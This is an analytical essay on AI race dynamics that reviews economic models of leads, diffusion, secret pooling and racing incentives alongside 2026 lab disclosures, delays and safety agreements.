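B stays exactly ten years behind A. Its relative position worsens only because ten years of growth make a bigger difference as growth speeds up.

Trade weakens the argument, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output and the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

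No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But if every country's output temporarily fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. At the growth rates Forethought imagines, its output might recover within weeks.

Forethought finds diffusion a more serious objection. Other countries can learn from using the leader's AI services and taking apart its exported robots. The leader's companies would also compete to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If American AI directed German workers in German factories, for example, many of the first advanced robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer.

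Once Forethought allows for diffusion, a country or bloc with the largest economy must also coordinate well and try hard to keep its technology from spreading if it is to outgrow the world. Forethought suggests that democracies might do this to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group might do it after seizing power. It considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

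A commenter in an online discussion of the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected diffusion to matter much less. As Kokotajlo had argued in 2019, leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they can't speed up as much as research does. The commenter thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade.

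This argument is most convincing if the followers have only human engineers. If they have capable AI of their own, or can buy access to the leader's, they can copy faster too. A leader that pays for its research by selling access to its models may therefore be helping customers copy its other inventions.

### When a lead sustains itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, simulated competition between two blocs to find out when an early lead lasts. The model measures the gap in the quality of their AI, *g*, in logarithms. Once any initial head start has faded, the gap changes each year by

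λ*g* + β*z*,

where *z* is the gap in how widely the blocs use AI and β is how much they learn from using it. λ combines two opposing forces. It is lower when the follower copies quickly, and higher when better AI helps the leader to improve its AI further.

Sytsma let λ vary from −0.30 to 0.50. If the leader's AI starts about 10% better than the follower's and neither learns from use, then after five years the leader's AI will be only 2% better when λ is −0.30 and 3.4 times as good when λ is 0.50.

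The upper figure depends directly on secrecy. Sytsma began with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automation makes progress four times as fast, the growth rate rises by 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. Sytsma assumed that half of this increase improves the quality of AI in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5.

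At that rate the gap, measured in logarithms, doubles about every 16 months. If half of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the gap would double every eight months. If none did, automation would stop adding to the lead, and ordinary copying would gradually close the gap.

Between 20% and 24% of simulation runs returned to equality. Between 39% and 62% led to a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. λ was positive in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap.

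These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a lasting lead is. Sytsma sampled λ uniformly from its range, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and in this model the gap grows whenever λ is positive. A narrower guess about how much of the speed-up stays private would produce very different results.

A lead can also last when λ is negative. Wider use of AI provides experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use, so a leader with more users can pull ahead even when methods spread. If chips are plentiful, the lead grows when the product of these two effects is larger than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. For example, if both gaps would close at 0.2 a year and both effects are 0.3, the lead grows because 0.09 is more than 0.04.

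Leads are easier to stop when λ is negative. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and chips, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where λ was negative, but only 12% of cases where it was positive.

Sytsma also notes that followers might copy faster when they are further behind. The gap would then level off, possibly at a very large size, instead of growing forever.

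### A leader and a follower

The RAND model puts copying and self-improvement into one number, so it can't show directly what a follower would do if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, keeps the two apart. Its takeoff starts at level 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, and ends at level 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress per month is

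0.0175 × 10^*F* × √(*x* × *K*),

where *F* is its present level, *K* is its computing power, which starts at 1, and *x* is the share of that power it uses to make its models more capable, normally half. The term 10^*F* makes research ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed.

The leader starts at a speed of 0.0123 a month, at which takeoff would last almost seven years. But its computing power doubles every six months, which makes research 2.8 times as fast after 18 months, and better AI makes it another ten times as fast. Together these raise the leader's speed 28-fold, and it finishes in 18 months.

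The follower starts six months behind, at a level of −0.058. Its progress per month is

0.0016 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B* + 0.106 × (*F* − *B*),

where *B* is its level and *t* is the number of months since the leader's takeoff began. Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power and its AI improve. The rest is diffusion, through which the follower closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

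At the start, the follower's own research contributes 0.0014 a month (0.0016 × 0.87) and diffusion from the leader contributes 0.0062 (0.058 × 0.106), so the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

If the leader stopped at this point and the follower kept its initial speed, it would catch up in under eight months. But diffusion falls by half when the gap does, and it ends when the follower draws level. With the follower's own research fixed at 0.0014 a month, catching up would take

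(1/0.106) × ln(1 + 0.0062/0.0014),

or about 16 months. Growth in computing power and improvements in AI reduce this to 12.

A follower that relies more on its own research would catch up sooner. All the followers in the table are six months behind and start at the same speed.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed compared with the leader's at the same level and date | Months to catch a halted leader |
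|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 |

The effect of less diffusion depends on whether the follower can replace it with its own research. If the follower with 81% diffusion learned from the leader at half the rate and did no extra research, it would need 14.9 months instead of 12.

These figures are inputs and results of a scenario, not measurements. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and the model works backwards from a six-month lead to get the 81%. A simpler version with constant speeds gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one. A six-month lag is similar to those observed between open-weight and closed models, but the catch-up time is much harder to check because no leading developer has stopped for long enough for its followers to catch up.

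Diffusion can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. The leader therefore stays ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In this scenario, the leader can do that with less than 1% of its computing power.

### Why the same lag matters more later

The leader takes 15 months to reach level 0.5 and three more to reach level 1. A follower three months behind is therefore only at level 0.5 when the leader finishes takeoff. The table shows how the gap in level grows for followers whose lag in months stays constant.

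| Months since takeoff began | Leader's level | Gap with a one-month lag | Gap with a three-month lag | Gap with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A steady lag of a few months between released models is therefore weak evidence that the followers would stay close during takeoff. The levels have no natural unit, so "halfway" is only a loose description. At level 0.5, AI makes research 3.2 times as productive as at the start, compared with ten times at level 1.

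If both developers work at full speed, the full model's equations put the follower at about 0.36 when the leader finishes. By then the follower's lag has shrunk from six months to a little under five, but the gap between them has grown elevenfold, from 0.058 to 0.64.

The follower's final level depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with research. The model keeps diffusion at 10.6% of the gap per month throughout, which fits the commenter's view that ideas leak at human speed. If followers used AI to copy faster, the rate might rise. The table shows the follower's final level at different diffusion rates, with its starting point and its own research the same in each case.

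| Speed of diffusion | Follower's level when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| 10.6% of the gap per month | 0.36 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.81 |

Without diffusion, this follower doesn't reach the start of takeoff before the leader completes it. But a follower with half the leader's computing power, used equally well, could also stay six months behind through its own research alone. It would be at 0.29 when the leader finished. Two followers with the same lag today could therefore fare very differently if the leader became more secretive.

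A longer takeoff would help followers only modestly. If the leader took 36 months instead of 18, a follower with a constant six-month lag would be at 0.40 instead of 0.29 when the leader finished. If the leader took nine months, the follower would be at 0.12. Progress in the model is fastest at the end even when the whole takeoff is slow, so a six-month lag still leaves the follower far behind.

### Pooling secrets late

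Most of these models treat diffusion as a steady process or leave it out. Labs could instead keep their methods secret for years and then combine them all at once. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short online post, points out that secretive labs might together know how to train a much more capable model than any of them could alone. If they cooperated when human-level AI seemed close, progress could suddenly speed up.

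The three-lab example shows how large the jump could be. After doubling its efficiency every year for three years in secret, each lab has improved 8-fold. If half of this progress, measured in doublings, is common to all three labs, combining their methods gives a 64-fold gain, with a factor of 2.8 from the methods they share and another 2.8 from each lab's own methods. Pooling therefore makes each lab's methods 8 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken another three years of separate work.

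Labs that had shared everything from the start would also have improved 64-fold in three years, so in this simple arithmetic, secrecy only delays the benefit of sharing. If takeoff required a 1,000-fold gain, labs that pooled their methods after five years would go from a 32-fold gain to about 1,000-fold at once. A forecaster who had extended the previous trend would have expected takeoff five years later.

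The real jump would probably be smaller, because labs that work in secret can't build on one another's discoveries. Their discoveries may also overlap more than the example assumes. The next table shows the jump after three years of secrecy for different amounts of overlap.

| Progress common to all three labs | Jump from pooling |
|---|---|
| None | 64-fold |
| Half | 8-fold |
| Three quarters | 2.8-fold |
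| Nine tenths | 1.5-fold |

Overlap between labs' secrets is likely to rise over time, because rivals rediscover old secrets or learn them from new employees. If each lab's separate discoveries stayed exclusive for only four months, about as long as it took DeepSeek to follow o1, the labs would never build up three years of secrets. Pooling their secrets would then make them only about 1.26 times as efficient. Less famous techniques may stay secret for longer, since outsiders don't know to look for them.

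Automation could make late pooling more important again. If research became ten times faster but discoveries still took four months to spread, each lab would have ten times as much exclusive progress at any moment. Pooling would then produce a 10-fold jump instead of a 1.26-fold one.

Some of the methods may not combine. Fogelson and colleagues mention innovations that work only with one company's models, hardware and software tools. A lab that built its training system around one kind of chip might gain little from a rival's methods for a different kind. A clear leader may also gain less from pooling than its followers, because it has already found much of what they know.

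Combining methods also takes time. Researchers have to test which ones work together and then train a new model, and the training run alone might take three months. In the 18-month takeoff, the leader goes from level 0.5 to level 1 in three months. Labs that started to pool their methods when the leader was at level 0.5 might not have their first combined model until the leader reached level 1.

The effect on takeoff could still be large if developers pooled their technical progress early. If an 8-fold gain in efficiency at the start of takeoff had the same effect on research as 8 times the computing power, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to just under nine months, according to the equation in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A 1.26-fold gain would shorten it only to about 17 months.

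Labs can pool computing power as well as methods. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the US government closes the AI projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Under the square-root rule, 2.5 times the computing power would make research about 1.6 times as fast, and an 8-fold gain from combining secret methods would make it 2.8 times as fast.

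Combining the secret methods would also put a fourth lab that had been level with the other three about three years behind them overnight.

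## 2026: withheld models, selective sharing and what full publication would do

How much labs could gain by pooling their secrets late depends on how much they are withholding. In 2026 the leading American companies withheld whole models as well as methods. They also began to share some previously withheld information, mostly about safety and their models' capabilities.

### Models that customers couldn't use

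Anthropic released its Mythos model in April only to selected users. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI made a similar choice about its Astra model, whose cybersecurity ability it classed as critical. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In November, Axios also reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

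A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but its own researchers can still use the model, while rivals can't distill it or use it in their research. Amodei's remark about a lost lead is therefore plausible for the commercial race, but Anthropic may have lost much less of its research lead, depending on how heavily its staff used Mythos during those months.

Anthropic is also making its algorithmic secrets harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If other labs had as many weaknesses, more technical progress may have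 spread through theft than the known cases suggest, and better security could now reduce that spread.

Outsiders learn about internal models mainly from evaluators. In October Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with its own outside assessors let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Under these rules, a company can hide its methods, but outsiders can still learn a good deal about its standing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes forecasters who predicted an earlier arrival of advanced AI after METR reported from inside Anthropic. He thought the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier, which would mean that METR mainly made the companies' existing disclosures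 believable.

### What the companies shared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged information about attempts to distil their models. This helps each of them detect copying and so reduces diffusion to other developers, but they learn nothing from it about training better models.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, so they may also exchange safety methods,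 but the meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

Safety practices also spread through recruitment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This works only for practices that outsiders can see, which labs have no wish to keep secret.

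### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI gave its rivals much more precise information in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely options. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7 and GPT-4's was about 2.5.

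OpenAI began to get groundbreaking mathematical results from its models when one reached about 0.76, or 2.1 options. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they have better ways to monitor AI systems. Rivals can't agree on such a limit without revealing roughly how advanced their models are, so OpenAI accepted the competitive disadvantage of doing so first.

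Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test data and because both companies split text into pieces the same way. Most other pairs of developers can't yet compare their scores directly.

Perplexity measures progress only in pretraining, which Mowshowitz thought left out at least half the picture. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of how the company had measured its models. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had only a small amount of suitable test data. He also questioned whether lower perplexity had caused the sudden improvement in mathematics, since the models were improving in many ways at once.

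OpenAI acknowledged another difficulty, that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some text is impossible to predict, so the limit is above zero. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed a third of its avoidable error if the limit is 0.50, but two thirds if it is 0.65. Developers could therefore agree on a number without knowing how large an advance it allows.

Even an imperfect measure can help a competitor decide where to spend money. OpenAI's scores hardly moved for almost three years and then improved quickly in 2026. The company attributed the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. A rival that had given up on large gains from pretraining now has a reason to try again, even though OpenAI hasn't explained how it achieved its gains.

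Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. He recognised that securities law might prevent this before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained the scores.

### Two labs find weaknesses in cryptography

In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES,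 a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, so safety explains this secrecy better than competition does.

The two companies' work also overlapped in the December case. Keeping one company's work secret would not have stopped the other from finding weaknesses of its own. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued that week that adversaries would make such discoveries even if legitimate researchers slowed down.

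The joint statement is weaker evidence about overlap in training methods. The two companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, or how many months apart they had found them. They would have had no reason to issue a joint statement if only one had found anything, so cases without overlap are less likely to become public. Any lab can also test its models on the same published ciphers, whereas each lab's training system is partly its own. Overlap in methods may still grow as AI systems take over more of the research, because similar models might try similar ideas.

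The table sorts the year's events by what they could tell a rival.

| Event in 2026 | What it revealed about methods | What it revealed about standing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos | Nothing | What the model could do, to selected users |
| Evaluators' reports on internal models | Very little | A good deal, apart from redactions |
| Exchanges about distillation | Ways to detect copying | Nothing |
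| White House Accord | Possibly safety methods | Nothing that companies must publish |
| Perplexity scores | Nothing | A good deal about pretraining |
| Statement on cryptography | Nothing | That unreleased models can help find such weaknesses |

None of these gave a competitor a method for training a more capable model.

### Why racing labs refuse to wait

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gan's November paper on prizes and shared hazard uses a model of competing labs to explain why they might race even when a catastrophe would ruin them all. The model has the same takeoff equations as *Agreements Have a Clock* but adds risk and a commercial prize.

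Each lab in the model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + Π × chance of winning).

*B* is a surviving lab's value without the prize, and Π is the value of becoming the commercial leader. Faster research ends takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research before each new level of capability.

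Suppose three labs are equally advanced and one considers taking an extra month. Let *V* be the amount by which total risk would fall if all three took the extra month. (Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when small.) The lab weighs three things.

- **Safety:** Only a third of the risk comes from its own research, so waiting alone reduces the total risk by *V*/3.
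- **Delay:** The lab receives its payoff a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, this costs it 0.25%.
- **The prize:** In Gan's example, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8%. Waiting a month therefore lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If Π is three times *B*, the lab expected to be worth 2*B* and loses about 0.05*B*, or 2.5%.

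The lab will wait only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. With *N* labs the condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value of all the labs.

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab loses its place in the race, and a month's delay reduces the total risk by the whole of *V*. The labs as a group should therefore wait whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25%. The racing labs need a month's delay to provide 33 times as much safety before they will wait.

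### What full publication changes

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. All the labs now work from the same frontier, so a lab that makes a discovery advances its rivals as much as itself. It can't get ahead, and its chance of winning the prize stays at one third however hard it works, so the prize no longer gives it a reason to hurry.

Publication also makes each lab take account of the whole risk. When the labs had separate frontiers, one lab's extra month of caution left the other two as dangerous as before. With a shared frontier, a lab that cuts its research enough to delay progress by a month delays it for everyone, so total risk falls by the whole of *V*. The lab loses only the 0.25% from waiting, so it voluntarily slows down to the same point as it would under a common rule.

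The table shows the results in Gan's main example. The takeoff time in the second row comes from applying Gan's equation to the research share given there.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race in secret | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full risk of its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
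| They keep separate frontiers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Capability research falls more than 800-fold between the first row and the last, but takeoff takes less than four times as long. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, large cuts have limited effects because computing power keeps growing and research speed depends only on its square root.

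Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and a 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Because these figures are assumed, the model's result is the gap between racing and the other arrangements. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, but takeoff lasts only about 48 months by the same equation. Below a racing risk of about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed spending on capability research. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% to 10%, though the questions weren't specifically about a fast takeoff.

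### Does openness speed progress or slow it?

Bostrom thought openness would plausibly speed AI development somewhat, and in the arithmetic for three labs, pooling was up to four times as fast as secrecy. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion because the model uses different assumptions about both discoveries and effort.

The model measures progress at the shared frontier by the labs' average effort. Three labs that publish everything therefore advance no faster than one lab working equally hard alone, as if their discoveries overlapped completely. Suppose instead that the labs' work doesn't overlap, and that pooling it has the same effect on research as tripling computing power. If the labs kept working as hard as before, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 12.5. If they responded to the new incentives as Gan expects, they would cut their research by a further two thirds, and takeoff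 would still last 69 months.

Whether openness speeds or slows takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much labs cut their effort when they can't get ahead. Gan's labs cut nearly all of it because better models earn them nothing until the end of takeoff. Real companies sell their models along the way, and a company whose customers pay more for better models has a reason to keep improving them even if its competitors improve equally, so 69 months is probably too long. The slowdown also depends on labs believing that the danger is large and would fall on them. A lab that thought its own work was safe would have much less reason to slow down.

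The years of open publication before 2023 don't settle what full publication would do. Progress was fast, but companies usually published after finishing the work, withheld some of it, and had little reason to think that a catastrophe was close. The AI industry has not yet tried anything like complete and immediate publication.

Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. With Gan's figures, a lab six months ahead of two equally advanced rivals has about a 44% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, so an embargo like DeepMind's would bring back part of the contest. Research that a lab never publishes has a similar effect. Each lab would therefore be tempted to withhold its best discovery, and publication would need some kind of enforcement.

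Foreign competitors are a harder problem. They could read everything American labs published, add their own secret discoveries and move ahead. If the American labs shared only among themselves, they would have to keep the findings from leaking, although thousands of employees would know them. Gan leaves foreign competitors out of the model.

The main results also fix safety research at 5% of computing power. When Gan raises that share to 25% at every lab, the racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the risk is about 4%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord would slow the race. Its audits might make labs more careful, but each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up.

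One lab slowing down alone can't substitute for a rule that applies to all labs. If one lab cuts the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe is still 57%.

### More firms, faster race

Takeoff is also faster and riskier with more competitors in Gan's model. Two racing labs finish takeoff in about 28 months with a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk. With more labs, each has more rivals to beat and takes a smaller share of the risk into account.

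Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

A firm can be better off racing even when it expects a loss, because dropping out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose there are four firms, each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner's prize is worth 60. If all four race, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, and if none occurs, each firm is equally likely to win. Each firm then expects to lose 40 and gain 9, a net loss of 31. If one firm drops out and the risk falls only to 38%, that firm expects to lose 38. It is therefore better off racing,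 although it would prefer that nobody did. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this helps explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

The paper's conclusion about restraint by a single firm is more optimistic than Gan's. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its rivals should also slow down, and all the firms may gain. In Gan's model, rivals barely respond to a small act of restraint when the prize is three times *B*, and would speed up if the prize were smaller.

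In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources may make them safer, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster.

In these models, partial openness could be worse than either secrecy or full publication. Published methods help more firms reach the frontier, which intensifies the race, while the methods each firm still keeps secret give it a reason to race. The reward for speed disappears only when firms publish nearly everything.

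### When nobody can see the rival's best model

If firms publish how advanced their AI is but not their methods, there is still a reward for getting ahead, but the disclosure can help rivals keep an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a fixed maximum. Safety improves at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they pace themselves, both advance only as fast as safety does.

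When the risk is low, the firms race because it isn't enough to deter them. When the risk is high, racing isn't in either firm's interest, even if it expects the other to race. Between these extremes, either outcome can last, because each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to do the same and race if it expects the other to race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because the rival uses new models internally before releasing them. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for the whole delay before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, eight months of hidden racing give the firm a lead equal to four months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

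The next table applies their formula to an example in which safety advances at half the maximum speed and firms discount future profits at 20% a year. A firm's profits grow by 5% a year if both firms pace themselves, by 10% if both race, and by 55% if it races while its rival does not. (All of these are continuous rates.)

| Disaster risk per year while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
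|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 7% | 3.4 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 23 months |

A four-month gap between internal use and release would therefore make the agreement unworkable if the risk is 7%, but not if it is 10%. Above 50%, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. A race also remains possible with any delay, so openness about internal models makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

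This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 finding that public knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. But in their model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it uses information about a close rival to decide how many precautions to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep changing speed, so each can threaten to race if it sees the other break the agreement. Disclosure should therefore be more useful to companies that have agreed on limits, as Pachocki proposes, than to companies that are only trying to win.

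Their threat must also remain credible. If automated research let a firm build a decisive lead before its rival could respond, even a short delay might be too long. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed maximum speed, which leaves out the acceleration that makes takeoff hard to monitor.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his argument that this is a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

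The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate from the project's model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research and development continue. A run that starts in January can use methods found in November and December, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

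Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a three-month gap between release dates. But if the later model is better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, Anthropic loses far less ground in capability than in time. A competitor that saw only the delayed start date would overestimate how much Anthropic had slowed down.

Lifland expected a larger delay from another of Anthropic's measures, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout takeoff, Lifland estimated, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that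 such a rule would delay automated research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delayed training run because it delays the help that every new model gives in building the next.

Outsiders can't easily check either measure. techtrenches.dev points out that only Anthropic's own documents give the original November date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay is more believable because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, where false statements carry legal risks. In the same filing, it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would still need to know what Anthropic was doing with its internal models in the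 meantime.
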